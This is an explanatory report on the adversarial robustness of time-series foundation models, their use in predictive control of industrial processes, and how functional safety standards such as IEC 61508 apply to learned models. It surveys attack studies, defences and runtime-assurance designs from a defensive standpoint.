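| Time-MoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
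| TabPFN-TS | not run | 0.52 to 2.50 |
| Chronos, small size | not run | 0.05 to 1.11 |

TimesFM was by far the most vulnerable model. On all eight datasets, the black-box attack did more damage to Time-MoE than the white-box one. An attacker who has the weights can also run the black-box attack, so its white-box figures understate the risk. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Time-MoE's gating, which sends each input through only some parts of the network, disrupts the gradients that PGD relies on.

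Chronos and TabPFN-TS were not tested with PGD because they sort values into bins, which leaves no usable gradient. Binning is an obstacle to this one method of attack, but it doesn't make the models safe. Attackers who have the weights can often replace the binning step with a smooth approximation that has a usable gradient.

UniTS seems the most robust, since it held up fairly well under both attacks. It was also about as accurate as TimesFM on clean data for most of the datasets, which casts doubt on the suggestion by Zhang and colleagues that accurate models are often more vulnerable.

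The targeted attacks tried to flip the forecast, halve it, double it or add a steady drift. With full access, they closed on average 58 to 80% of the gap between the original forecast and the target for TimesFM, and 32 to 64% for Moirai. For UniTS, the forecast ended up further from the target in three of the five cases. Changing only part of the forecast was harder. The attack closed 27 to 47% of the gap for TimesFM and at most 19% for Moirai, and it moved the forecasts of UniTS and Time-MoE away from the target. An attacker trying to hide the one hour in which a bearing overheats would therefore have had less success than one trying to lower the whole forecast.

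Readings just before the start of the forecast generally had the most influence. This helps an intruder on the network, who can alter new values but not the plant's archive. Larger versions of a model tended to be more vulnerable to projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, although TimesFM's 500-million-parameter version was less affected than the smaller one.

Longer windows improved accuracy on clean data but increased the damage from attacks. When the attacker altered half of the readings, lengthening the window from 128 to 512 readings raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. But the attacker then altered 256 readings instead of 64, so the test doesn't separate the effect of a longer window from the effect of more false data.

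### How small were the changes?

Zhang and colleagues call the perturbations "minimal", but their limits seem too large for that description. Under the loosest limit, the attacker could change every reading in the window by up to one full variance, and the averages in the table include results from that setting. Their example plots of steered forecasts use values of ε up to 5.

Scaling the allowed change by the variance also makes it depend on the unit of measurement. If a bearing's temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C, its variance is 4, so ε = 1 allows a change of 4 °C, or two standard deviations. In Fahrenheit, the standard deviation is 3.6 and the variance is about 13, so the same ε allows a change of 13 °F, which is 7.2 °C. Unless the data are standardised first, which makes the variance and the standard deviation both 1, the same ε allows a different change on each dataset,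 relative to its standard deviation.

On the electricity data, TimesFM's error without the attack was 27% of the average load, and the attack added about 27 times that error. The typical forecast under attack was therefore off by roughly seven times the average load, and a simple range check would reject it. The targeted attacks are more worrying in practice, because a forecast that has been halved can still look plausible.

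An attacker altering a live data stream also has to choose each false reading before knowing the readings that follow. Successive windows overlap, so that reading stays in the input for many forecasts, and the attacker can't pick a new false value for the same moment in every window. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) handles the overlap by keeping the change at each moment the same across windows. Of the attacks it compared, only its own consistently raised the error for all four forecasters and all three datasets.

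### Newer models and open weights

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the newer models, with results for the 500-million-parameter TimesFM-2.0. The model received 256 hourly readings of electricity load from northern Illinois and forecast the next 48 hours. A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack with a perturbation scale of 0.2 raised the mean absolute error from 0.257 to 0.665.

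The added error is 1.6 times the clean error, far below the 15 to 49 times in the earlier test. In this test, the perturbations were probably smaller, the model was the larger version, and the attack pushed the forecast towards a fixed value of zero instead of making it as wrong as possible. The attack still cut the share of variation that the forecast explained (R²) from 77% to 16%, not much better than always forecasting the average. If 0.2 is the most that a reading could change, in the same units as the error, the model also roughly doubled the falsification, whereas a forecast that repeats the last reading could have moved by no more than 0.2.

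Black-box attacks also raised forecasting error across three energy datasets, by 32 to 91% for TimesFM and by 28 to 175% for TimeGPT, a commercial model with unpublished weights.

The closest evidence for Chronos-2 is the test by Kaljevic and colleagues with errors in the future covariates, but those errors were random, not chosen by an attacker. Chronos-2 processes readings as continuous numbers, so it no longer has the binning that ruled out PGD on the original Chronos. It also compresses outliers, which should weaken large false readings but leave small ones almost unchanged. It is not known whether Chronos-2 is more or less vulnerable than the original.

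An attacker could easily get a model to practise on. *Decouple to Reuse* (2026) gives download addresses for Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TTM. If a plant uses one of these unchanged, the attacker can download an exact copy and use it to prepare false readings without querying the plant's system.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but perhaps not enough to stop attacks designed for the original model. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) points to evidence from research on image models that attacks built on a public pretrained network can still work on models derived from it. The same may well be true of forecasters fine-tuned from Chronos or TimesFM.

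### What physics rules out

Power engineers have studied a more constrained version of this threat, called false data injection, since at least 2009, when Liu, Ning and Reiter described it for electricity grids. The attacker changes some of the measurements on their way to the control centre. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) explains that the altered readings have to fit the unaltered ones the operator still receives. The attacker also has to balance stealth against impact.

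Suppose 100 litres of water a second enter a station through one pipe and leave through two others, at 60 and 40. If an attacker changes the 60 reading to 50, the outflows add up to only 90, and a simple balance check catches the change. An attacker who controls all three meters can report 90 in and 50 and 40 out, which balances. The pump's motor current may still reveal the tampering, because it depends on the true flow.

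Equipment also limits how fast genuine readings can change. A valve that takes 30 seconds to close can't be shut one second after the command, and a heavy bearing housing can't warm by 20 °C between two readings. Zhang and colleagues attacked single series without such constraints, so their results probably overstate how much damage an attacker could do unnoticed in a well-instrumented plant. A pump whose only sensor is a thermometer has much less of this protection.

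False readings can still satisfy physical constraints. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) simulates attacks confined to one zone of a grid. Readings outside the zone stay true, power still balances, and the control centre receives a false but plausible picture of the grid. In a stricter version, the attacker also keeps the residuals close to their normal pattern, so a residual-based detector has little evidence of the attack.

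Building physics into a network does help with cruder falsifications. *Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks* (2025) tested a voltage estimator on 12 substations while adding noise and constant errors to some measurements. Every method became less accurate, but the networks with physics-based layers lost less accuracy than the purely data-driven ones because those layers helped reject contradictory readings.

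Time-series foundation models have no balance equations built in. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) proposes TimesFM as a second detector alongside one based on a model of the plant. In that setup, TimesFM forecasts each channel separately, so it can't detect when the readings from two meters are inconsistent with each other.

The manufacturer's temperature limit is a good alarm threshold only if the readings are true. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) finds that fixed limits offer little or no protection against false readings, because an attacker can disturb the real process while reporting normal values. It cites the Stuxnet worm as an example of an attack that stayed hidden. It also analyses attacks that trigger alarms exactly as often as the detector normally raises false ones, so operators see nothing unusual.

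Attackers have already falsified the data that operators see. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with other US agencies, describes a campaign that has been disrupting equipment since at least March 2026. The hackers used the internet to reach programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. They changed the control programs and manipulated the data on operators' screens at water, energy and government facilities. The changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without warning. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

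The hackers did not need to fool a forecasting model, since anyone who can rewrite the shutdown logic has little reason to craft subtle inputs for one. But if a plant relied on its controllers' alarms to catch a manipulated forecast, the same intrusion could have compromised both the forecasting model and the alarms.

### What the defences cost

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs, has had mixed results. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) fine-tuned a forecaster this way. On road traffic data, the error under attack fell by 5%, but the error on clean inputs rose by 6%. On river flow data, the error under attack fell by 16% and the clean error by 31%. The river flow model had become more accurate in general but no harder to attack, since the error that the attack added rose from 1.4 to 2.8.

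*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) reports a better result for a small classifier that helps align particle-accelerator equipment. Accuracy under attack rose by 4.7 to 18.6%, depending on the size of the perturbation, and clean accuracy rose by 0.4%. Both studies used networks built for one task. Retraining a foundation model this way would take far more computing, and no one seems to have measured the benefit.

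Detection doesn't require changing the model. The detector by Ma and colleagues splits the input into several sparser series, for example by taking every third reading from different starting points, and forecasts each one. Ordinary data should give similar forecasts. An attack tuned to the full window tends to fail when most of the readings are missing, so the forecasts disagree.

In the main tests on TimesFM, which used thinned series of 85 readings, the detector missed at most 2% of the attacks, including the white-box ones. Its false-alarm rate was between 0 and 3.9%, although the threshold was meant to give 1%. With thinned series of other lengths, tested on the Illinois data, it missed up to 6.8% of the attacks, and the false-alarm rate reached 5.8%. Each dataset had only about 100 clean windows, so these rates are based on a handful of errors. At a 3.9% false-alarm rate, a system that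 forecasts every hour would raise about one false alarm a day, and one that forecasts every minute would raise about 56. Each check on TimesFM also takes three extra forecasts.

The detector also caught an attack that altered only 40% of the readings. An attacker who knows how the detector works would be a harder test, because they could look for changes that mislead all the thinned series in the same way. Crude falsifications may also get through, because the main version compares forecasts by their correlation, which ignores a shift they all share. If someone lowers every reading by 3 °C, all the forecasts drop by 3 °C and their correlation stays the same.

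A certified bound is a mathematical limit on how much an attack of a given size can change the output. The usual method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting forecasts. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) gives such bounds for probabilistic forecasts, and *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) extends them to several channels.

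The guarantee is possible because the noise makes true and altered inputs hard to tell apart. Let p be the probability that the forecast from a noisy copy exceeds some limit, such as 80 °C. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's changes have a combined size ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of their squares, then a standard result is that p can change by at most

2Φ(‖δ‖ / 2σ) − 1,

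where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds for any model. Suppose σ is half of the signal's standard deviation and the attacker changes each affected reading by a tenth of a standard deviation.

| Altered readings | Largest possible change in p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 percentage points |
| 16 | 31 percentage points |
| 128 | 74 percentage points |
| 8,192, Chronos-2's full window | practically 100 percentage points |

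The bound is useful if an attacker can alter only a few readings, but worthless if they can alter a long window. Adding more noise tightens the bound but hides more of the signal the model needs. The model also has to run many times for each forecast.

Authentication protects the readings rather than the model. The sensor adds a cryptographic code to each value so the receiver can check that nobody changed it on the way. Many plants lack authentication. Cyware's *Coordinated Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026), a security company's briefing, reports that hackers disrupted water utilities in at least 12 US states that summer. The controllers were reachable from the public internet and used protocols that do not authenticate. Few figures seem to be published on the cost of replacing such equipment. Authentication can't stop someone from cooling the thermometer itself or taking over the device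 that adds the codes.

Engineers can also check whether a sensor is reporting the real process by adding a small known signal to the control commands and looking for it in the readings. If an attacker replays old readings, the signal will be missing. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) warns that a signal strong enough for a reliable check may disturb the process more than is acceptable in a safety-critical system.

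A second, independent thermometer avoids that disturbance if it is wired directly to the pump's shutdown switch and has no connection to the plant network. The plant has to buy and maintain the extra instrument, but it works regardless of what the forecasting model does, and an intruder on the network can't alter its readings. If it also sends readings to the model, that connection should be one-way so that nobody can use it to reach the switch.

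## What changes when the model's output drives a controller?

An error in the forecast affects the controller's action, which changes the sensor readings used for the next forecast. The model also has to predict the effects of actions that have rarely or never been tried at the plant, and software that searches for the best action tends to choose one that turns out worse than the model predicted. Nearly all the published tests are simulations, mostly of heating systems. Some pretrained models controlled the simulated buildings better than conventional methods did, but in one study the most accurate forecaster did far worse than a simple thermostat-like controller.

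### Advice, set-points and direct control

At the lowest level of automation, an operator reads the model's forecast, compares it with other instruments and decides what to do, as customers of Siemens' Senseye do. Even this use can require more accuracy than a model achieves. Za'ter and Hodge judged the zero-shot errors in their Texas tests far too high for practical grid operations.

At the next level, software chooses a set-point, such as the temperature of the water leaving a heat pump, within limits an engineer sets. An ordinary controller then adjusts the equipment to reach it. Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, used Chronos-2 this way in 17 simulated houses, for two days each. The software could choose water temperatures between 20 and 60 °C, provided they were within 5 K of the range that a reference controller used.

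In direct control, the software itself commands the heater, valve or motor. *Control Foundation Models across Changing Block Diagrams* (2026) describes the purest form, in which no separate planner compares alternatives. Its pretrained model predicts the next control inputs from past inputs and outputs. A simulated plant receives the first of these inputs, and the model predicts again from the result.

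Batteries are an easier case. *FM-CAC* (2026) uses pretrained forecasts to manage a battery that powers a small computer, and *LiFT-MPC* (2026) simulates trading stored energy at real prices from 2023 and 2024. A small battery hardly affects the market, so the model can forecast the price without accounting for when the battery will charge or discharge. A bearing's temperature, by contrast, depends on how the controller runs the pump.

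Little has been documented about foundation models controlling real equipment. An earlier study, *Can Time-Series Foundation Models Perform Building Energy Management Tasks?* (2025), used thermostat data and a test designed around control, but compared only forecasts. Amria and colleagues cite two newer papers, one whose title mentions validation on an industrial sulphur dioxide process and another whose title mentions validation on hardware. The sulphur dioxide validation could have used recorded data rather than a plant under the model's control.

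Companies describe more ambitious systems, though these are not time-series foundation models pretrained on data from many fields. Imubit, which sells optimisation software to process plants, trains what it calls a Foundation Process Model on a plant's own data. It says plants can start in advisory mode and later let the software write set-points to the control system. IBM's *How foundation models can help make steel and cement production more sustainable* describes one model per type of process, such as cement mills, which engineers fine-tune for each site. Neither account gives failure rates.

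### How predictive control works

Most of these systems use model predictive control, which repeats the following steps:

1. Collect the latest readings.
2. Propose a sequence of future actions, such as the heating power for each quarter of an hour over the next 12 hours.
3. Forecast the temperatures that would follow from those actions.
4. Calculate the cost of the plan from the forecast.
5. Try other plans and keep the cheapest.
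6. Apply only its first action, wait for new readings and start again.

Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Very Exciting*, give each step of a plan the cost

ε² + u² + 10 · (u − previous u)²,

where ε is the number of degrees by which the forecast leaves the comfort range and u is the heating power, from 0 to 1. If the forecast is half a degree too cold and the power rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the cost is 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.40 = 1.01. The last term discourages abrupt changes.

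There are far too many possible plans to try them all, so Amria and colleagues' planner samples 32 at random, keeps the best eight and samples new ones near them. After four rounds it has scored 95 plans, and 15 minutes later it starts again.

Repeating the cycle of measurement, forecast and action corrects many errors because each new measurement replaces an old forecast. It helps less when the model misjudges the effects of the controller's actions, since the model may repeat the mistake in every cycle.

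### Accurate forecasts, poor control

Raisch and colleagues pretrained small neural networks on 64 simulated buildings and used them, without further training, to heat 32 others for a month. Some networks learned from ordinary operation, in which a controller holds the room near its set-point. Others learned from excitation, in which the heating is deliberately varied, for example by ramping between zero and full power. The table gives average errors for predictions one hour ahead.

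| Prediction model | Error in ordinary operation | Error during predictive control | Cost of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary data | 0.033 K | 1.313 K | 15,703 |
| LSTM, ordinary data | 0.075 K | 1.144 K | 4,597 |
| Simple network (MLP), ordinary data | 0.069 K | 3.564 K | 81,198 |
| Transformer, ramps | 0.140 K | 0.140 K | 637 |
| MLP, ramps | 0.273 K | 0.257 K | 607 |
| Linear model, refitted daily | 0.10 K | 0.66 K | 649 |
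| Conventional PI controller | no forecast | no forecast | 964 |

The model that was most accurate in ordinary operation led to a control cost 16 times that of the PI controller, which reacts only to the difference between the measured temperature and the set-point. When the planner used this model, it heated the buildings in ways that were absent from the training data, and the model's error rose fortyfold. With the MLP trained on ordinary data, the planner used about half as much heating as with the one trained on ramps, but nearly all of its control cost came from discomfort. The MLP had probably learned that rooms stay warm, because a controller had always kept them warm in its training data.

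The data for these networks came only from buildings of one general type, and the planner received perfect weather forecasts, so the good results probably overstate real-world performance. The comparison between the two kinds of training data is still convincing, because the excited data produced better control with all three network designs.

Chronos-2 had a similar weakness in tests by Amria and colleagues. They simulated each house under seven heating plans, with the same starting point and weather, and compared the predicted differences in room temperature with the true ones. In one example with 21 days of ordinary history, Chronos-2 forecast the temperature well, but its forecast did not change when the planned water temperature rose by 6 K. Longer ordinary histories reduced the forecast error but did not improve the predicted response to heating changes. That response approached the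 right size only when the history contained strong test changes, which would use energy and disturb residents. As in the earlier coolant example, the danger is that records of a controlled process hide the effect of the control.

The results are less clear when the models control the houses. The cost below is energy use plus ten times a measure of discomfort, and the initial history came from ordinary operation.

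| Prediction model | Cost with 2 days of history | Cost with 5 days of history |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 365 | 179 |
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 224 | 318 |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned, with averages of past control inputs | 141 | 146 |

Zero-shot Chronos-2 beat the linear model with two days of history and lost to it with five, partly because two days were too few to fit the linear model well. Chronos-2 also did worse with five days than with two, although more history generally improves its forecasts. Amria and colleagues suggest that the planner's own actions entered the history and served as test changes. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with ordinary operation filling more of a five-day window than of a two-day one, as would be expected. A version of Chronos-2 fine-tuned on 131 other simulated houses did best of the three with both history lengths. With five days,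 it led the linear model by 33 points (standard error 14.5).

In *ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026), a frozen Chronos-Bolt forecasts only how the temperature would develop without heating or cooling, and a separate 195-parameter model adds the effect of the equipment. An engineer fixes the direction of that effect in advance, so the model can't predict that cooling warms a room. In three simulated two-week periods, a controller using this combination reduced discomfort by 33 to 84% and energy use by 4 to 9% compared with the building's standard controller. A version without Chronos-Bolt led to less discomfort than the combination in one period and more in the other two.

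Wang's warning about a conventional model fitted to ordinary records needs some qualification because it combines results from two climates. In the cold climate, the model had the lowest forecast error and predicted the direction of the effect correctly 93% of the time, though its error in the size of the effect was almost twice ThermoForce's. In the hot climate, it predicted the wrong direction for nearly all cooling effects, but its forecast error was also the highest of the models compared.

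*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem objective mismatch. Developers train a model to predict the next step and hope that this also makes it good for control. *On the improvement of model-predictive controllers* (2023) argues instead that control quality depends mainly on prediction accuracy. Raisch and colleagues' results partly reconcile the two views. Accuracy in ordinary operation was misleading, but error measured during predictive control rose roughly in line with control cost. Even that error did not rank the good models correctly, since the MLP trained on ramps had a larger error than the Transformer but a lower control cost.

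A more accurate forecast can be less useful to a controller, even when the controller doesn't influence the quantity being forecast. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) compared models on five years of prices in Germany, Poland and Spain. TabPFN models beat two specialised benchmarks on every statistical measure in all three markets. But battery owners willing to take little risk earned more with one of those benchmarks.

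### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 actions, each with a true penalty of 10, and picks the one with the lowest predicted penalty. The model's prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 100 predictions is on average about 2.5 below the true value, so the chosen action appears to have a penalty of about 7.5 when its true penalty is 10.

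| Actions compared | Average predicted cost of the chosen action | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 10 |

Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse. James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced the term in a 2006 paper, and the online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example with three options. In a real planner, similar plans have similar errors, so comparing 95 plans has a smaller effect than it would if their errors were independent.

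In this example the chosen action costs more than predicted, but this does no harm because every action has the same true cost. Harm arises when the model's predictions are less accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose 50 familiar actions each cost 10 and their prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, while 50 unfamiliar actions each cost 13 and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. The lowest predicted cost will be about 9.6 among the familiar actions and about 8.5 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will therefore choose an unfamiliar action roughly nine times out of ten, at a cost 3 higher than necessary. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about learned controllers, which may steer toward the few situations in which an otherwise accurate model is wrong.

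A controller can perform worse when it spends more computation searching for a plan. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners that use learned models of camera images to move simulated robots and other objects. On a task with 148 navigation problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30, even though the model predicted steadily better results. The model's predictions gave no reliable warning of the failures. Restricting actions to the range in the training data raised success to 52% on this task but lowered it on two others, because a planner can combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts. Limits on a plant's set-points would have the same weakness.

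The effect was small or absent in six of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, where the final plan lost at most 8% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. On the navigation task, the planner also exploited incorrect position labels in the training data. Tian and colleagues raised its success rate to 76% by training a small network to infer the actions from the predicted images and penalising plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. Nobody seems to have tried this check on industrial sensor data, where several actions may lead to the same readings.

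Another remedy is to train the model on the planner's mistakes. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) runs the planned actions in an accurate simulator and adds the results to the training data. A plant without such a simulator would have to run the doubtful actions on the real machine to collect the same data.

A planner can also exploit effects that its objective omits. In *FM-CAC*, drawing power from the battery adds no penalty until the battery recharges. If recharging falls beyond the planning horizon, the planner can empty the battery without penalty, even when this forces a recharge later at a bad time. The system therefore adds a penalty for the expected recharge. A planner that runs a pump hard today would need a similar correction if the wear appeared next month.

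### How errors and delays destabilise a loop

Suppose a tank's level is 10 cm too high and a controller tries to remove the whole error in one step. This works if the model predicts the valve's effect correctly. But if the model predicts only 40% of the true effect, the controller moves the valve 2.5 times as far as it should, and the error grows with each correction, from 10 cm above the target to 15 cm below it, then to 22.5 cm above.

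This could happen with pretrained models, which predicted at most half of the true pressure response in the wind-tunnel tests described earlier. A predictive controller that spreads its corrections over many steps would be at less risk, but underpredicting the response still pushes it towards overcorrection.

Delay has a similar effect even when the model is right. Suppose a controller corrects a tank's level by 1.2 times the measured error at each step. With current readings, the level goes from 10 cm above the target to −2, 0.4 and −0.08 cm. If each reading is one step old, the level swings back and forth with successive peaks of −14, +19 and −26 cm, because the controller keeps correcting an error that has already changed. The table shows how large the correction can be in this simple tank before the swings start to grow.

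| Age of the reading | Largest correction, as a multiple of the error |
|---|---|
| current | 2.0 |
| 1 step | 1.0 |
| 2 steps | 0.62 |
| 4 steps | 0.35 |

A sensor far downstream delays control, and so does computing a plan. Raisch and colleagues' planners took 0.8 to 9.5 seconds per update, which is fast enough for a building that needs a decision every 15 minutes, but faster processes leave less time. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026), a study of fusion experiments, the best predictive controller needed about 42 milliseconds per cycle, while a network trained to output the action directly needed 0.29 milliseconds. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) found that the horizon with the best offline results did not measurably improve control and took 90 milliseconds to compute, compared with 29 for the shortest horizon.

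The plant can change too. *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026) tested controllers on a simulated population of nerve cells whose response to the same input could strengthen or weaken. A neural-network controller failed when the response was strong, but a simple linear model that kept re-estimating the response strength still worked. Giving the network that single estimate removed the failure. A worn valve or a new impeller could change a plant's response in the same way.

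Average forecast error doesn't show whether errors push the process back towards its target or further away. When Raisch and colleagues gave comfort violations 100 times their usual weight, the linear model had a median cost of 6,610, but a quarter of the buildings had costs of about ten million or more. They suggest the controller made larger changes and began to oscillate. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021) argues that even knowing the largest error on a test set is not enough for control design, and that engineers should test the stability of the whole loop.

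### Monitor, switching rule and fallback

Runtime assurance lets a plant use a controller that nobody can fully verify. A monitor checks a few measured quantities, and a switching rule transfers control to a fallback controller when the process gets too close to a limit. The fallback can be as simple as closing the inlet valve. Engineers have to verify these three parts thoroughly, but they don't have to prove that the forecasting model is right.

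The switching rule depends on how fast things can go wrong. If a tank's level rises at most 2 cm per second and the fallback needs 5 seconds to stop the rise, the fallback must take over at least 10 cm below the limit. That assumes a perfect sensor read continuously. If the monitor reads the level once a second, the tank can rise another 2 cm before the monitor reacts, and if the sensor can be wrong by 3 cm, the margin grows to

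2 × (5 + 1) + 3 = 15 cm.

With a limit of 300 cm, the monitor should therefore switch at a reading of 285 cm. It should return control only once the reading falls well below that, say to 270 cm, or after an operator's reset. Otherwise the two controllers could alternate every few seconds and wear out the valve.

Within these assumptions, the tank stays below its limit even if a bad command is sent because the model mispredicted an unfamiliar load, the planner exploited an error or an attacker manipulated the forecast. *A Transformer Tube-Based Model Predictive Control Method Under Model Mismatches* adds robust constraints to the planner to limit the harm from a wrong model. These constraints can reduce the number of takeovers, but they are part of the same software as the planner, so they can't replace the independent monitor.

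The protection covers only the monitored limits. A high-level monitor won't stop the planner from emptying the tank and running the pump dry. It also fails if a second inflow makes the level rise at 4 cm per second, or if the inlet valve sticks. Some processes are harder to stop than a filling tank. A heated vessel can keep warming after the heater switches off, so its margin has to allow for the stored heat. A runaway chemical reaction may pass a point after which no fallback works.

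The arrangement fails most directly when the planner and monitor share a faulty sensor. Suppose the target is 260 cm and the level sensor sticks at 250 cm. The planner keeps filling the tank because the level seems too low, and the monitor never switches because the reading stays below its 285 cm threshold. If the sensor instead reads 20 cm too low, the monitor doesn't react until the true level reaches 305 cm. The monitor therefore needs its own sensor, preferably of a different type, so that the same dirt, power failure or calibration mistake is less likely to affect both. The fallback must not depend on the faulty reading either. Closing a valve completely needs no level measurement, but a fallback that tries to hold the tank at 260 cm would keep filling it.

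## What do safety standards and laws require of such a model?

Safety standards and laws require very little of a model that only advises a maintenance crew, but a great deal if people's safety depends on it. The main safety standard limits how often a safety function may fail and prescribes how engineers must develop its software, but engineers have no settled way to show that a large learned model meets those requirements. EU law adds duties for some learned safety components from January 2027, though it is still unclear whether those duties apply to a model that stopped learning before it was sold.

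### How functional safety limits failures

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system acting correctly when something goes wrong, such as a switch that stops an overheating pump. A thick wall around the pump also protects people, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't have to act. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Chemical plants and refineries mostly use the process-industry version, IEC 61511. The main part of IEC 61511 dates from 2016 in the set that IEC (2026) sells.

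The work starts with a hazard analysis. Suppose a pump moves a flammable solvent, and a seized bearing could break the seal and start a fire. The engineers estimate that such a fire would happen once every 20 years without protection, and the company will accept one every 10,000 years. Protection therefore has to make the fire 500 times rarer.

The engineers then specify a safety function, for example that the motor must lose power within two seconds when the bearing passes 90 °C. The function includes the thermometer, the logic that compares the reading with the limit, and the switch that cuts the power. If any of these fails, the pump keeps running.

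IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how often they may fail dangerously.

| Level | On demand: average chance of failing when needed | Continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

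The on-demand limits apply to functions that a plant needs at most once a year, such as this shutdown. The hourly limits apply to functions it needs more often or all the time, such as a controller that limits a machine's speed while people work beside it. If the shutdown is the pump's only protection, it may fail at most once in 500 demands, which puts it in SIL 2.

### Random faults, design errors and learned models

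Hardware wears out at random moments, so engineers can estimate a failure rate from experience with thousands of similar parts. Suppose the shutdown develops a hidden dangerous fault once in a million hours, and a technician tests it once a year. On average, a fault stays hidden for half a year, so the chance that the shutdown fails when needed is about

10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044,

or one in 228. That is within SIL 2 but misses this pump's target of one in 500. Testing every three months lowers it to about one in 900. A second, independent shutdown would help even more.

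None of this works for design errors. If a programmer types 900 °C instead of 90 °C, every copy of the software fails every time, so adding a second copy doesn't help. For such errors, IEC 61508 therefore prescribes specifications, reviews, tests and record-keeping instead of a failure rate. These requirements become stricter with the level, and meeting them earns a rating called systematic capability. A SIL 2 function must meet the numerical limit for its hardware and have a systematic capability of 2.

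A learned model's mistakes count as design errors. If the weights are fixed and the software adds no randomness, the same readings always produce the same forecast. Two copies of Chronos-2 running in parallel would therefore both lose the absolute temperature when they scale the readings, so the second copy gives no protection against this error.

The usual remedies for design errors are hard to apply to these models. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace the 90 °C limit from the hazard analysis to a line of code and to the test that checks it. With a network of 120 million weights, the team can document the training data and the test results, but it can't identify the weights that are supposed to detect a hot bearing. Fine-tuning may change all of the weights at once, so the earlier tests no longer apply to the new version.

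The model's mistakes can also look random to the operator, because they occur whenever certain readings arrive. But a failure rate measured at one plant carries over to another much less easily for a model than for a relay, because the model's rate depends on which loads, faults and sensors it encounters.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

The software part of IEC 61508's 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This is not a general ban on learned models, but the edition gives little guidance on using them.

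The most direct guidance so far is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. As the testing company Nemko points out, it sets no mandatory requirements.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology by how well engineers can check it. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but other methods can make up for the shortfall. No adequate set of methods is known for Class III. A small decision tree with readable rules might be in Class I, but a large pretrained transformer is in Class II if its developers can produce convincing evidence by other methods, and in Class III otherwise.

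The technical report also distinguishes AI that is part of a safety function from AI that can affect one indirectly. Maintenance advice can fall into the second group. If a crew stops its monthly inspections because a model reports healthy bearings, bearings may seize more often, and the shutdown will then have to act more often. If it has to act once every five years instead of once every 20, fires become four times as likely, even though the shutdown is as reliable as before.

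ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements and has been in their work programme since May 2024. Part 2 will give guidance. According to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, it will keep the three uses in TR 5469 and also include details on machine learning and general advice on how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 will give examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. None of the three parts seems to have been published by early December 2026, so a manufacturer can't yet certify a product against them.

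A third edition of IEC 61508 is close. The final vote at IEC closed on 13 November 2026, and the 2010 edition applies until the new one is out. The revision clarifies the difference between the SIL a function needs and the systematic capability its parts achieve. The hardware part has new requirements on diagnostics and on faults that disable several components together, according to IEC. The software part adds requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change, and on traceability throughout the software's life.

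The new software part also has a separate annex on "data driven systems", according to IEC's list of changes. In the 2010 edition, that term means general-purpose software that is adapted to one application by a set of data, such as a railway signalling program configured for a particular station, so the annex may not be about machine learning.

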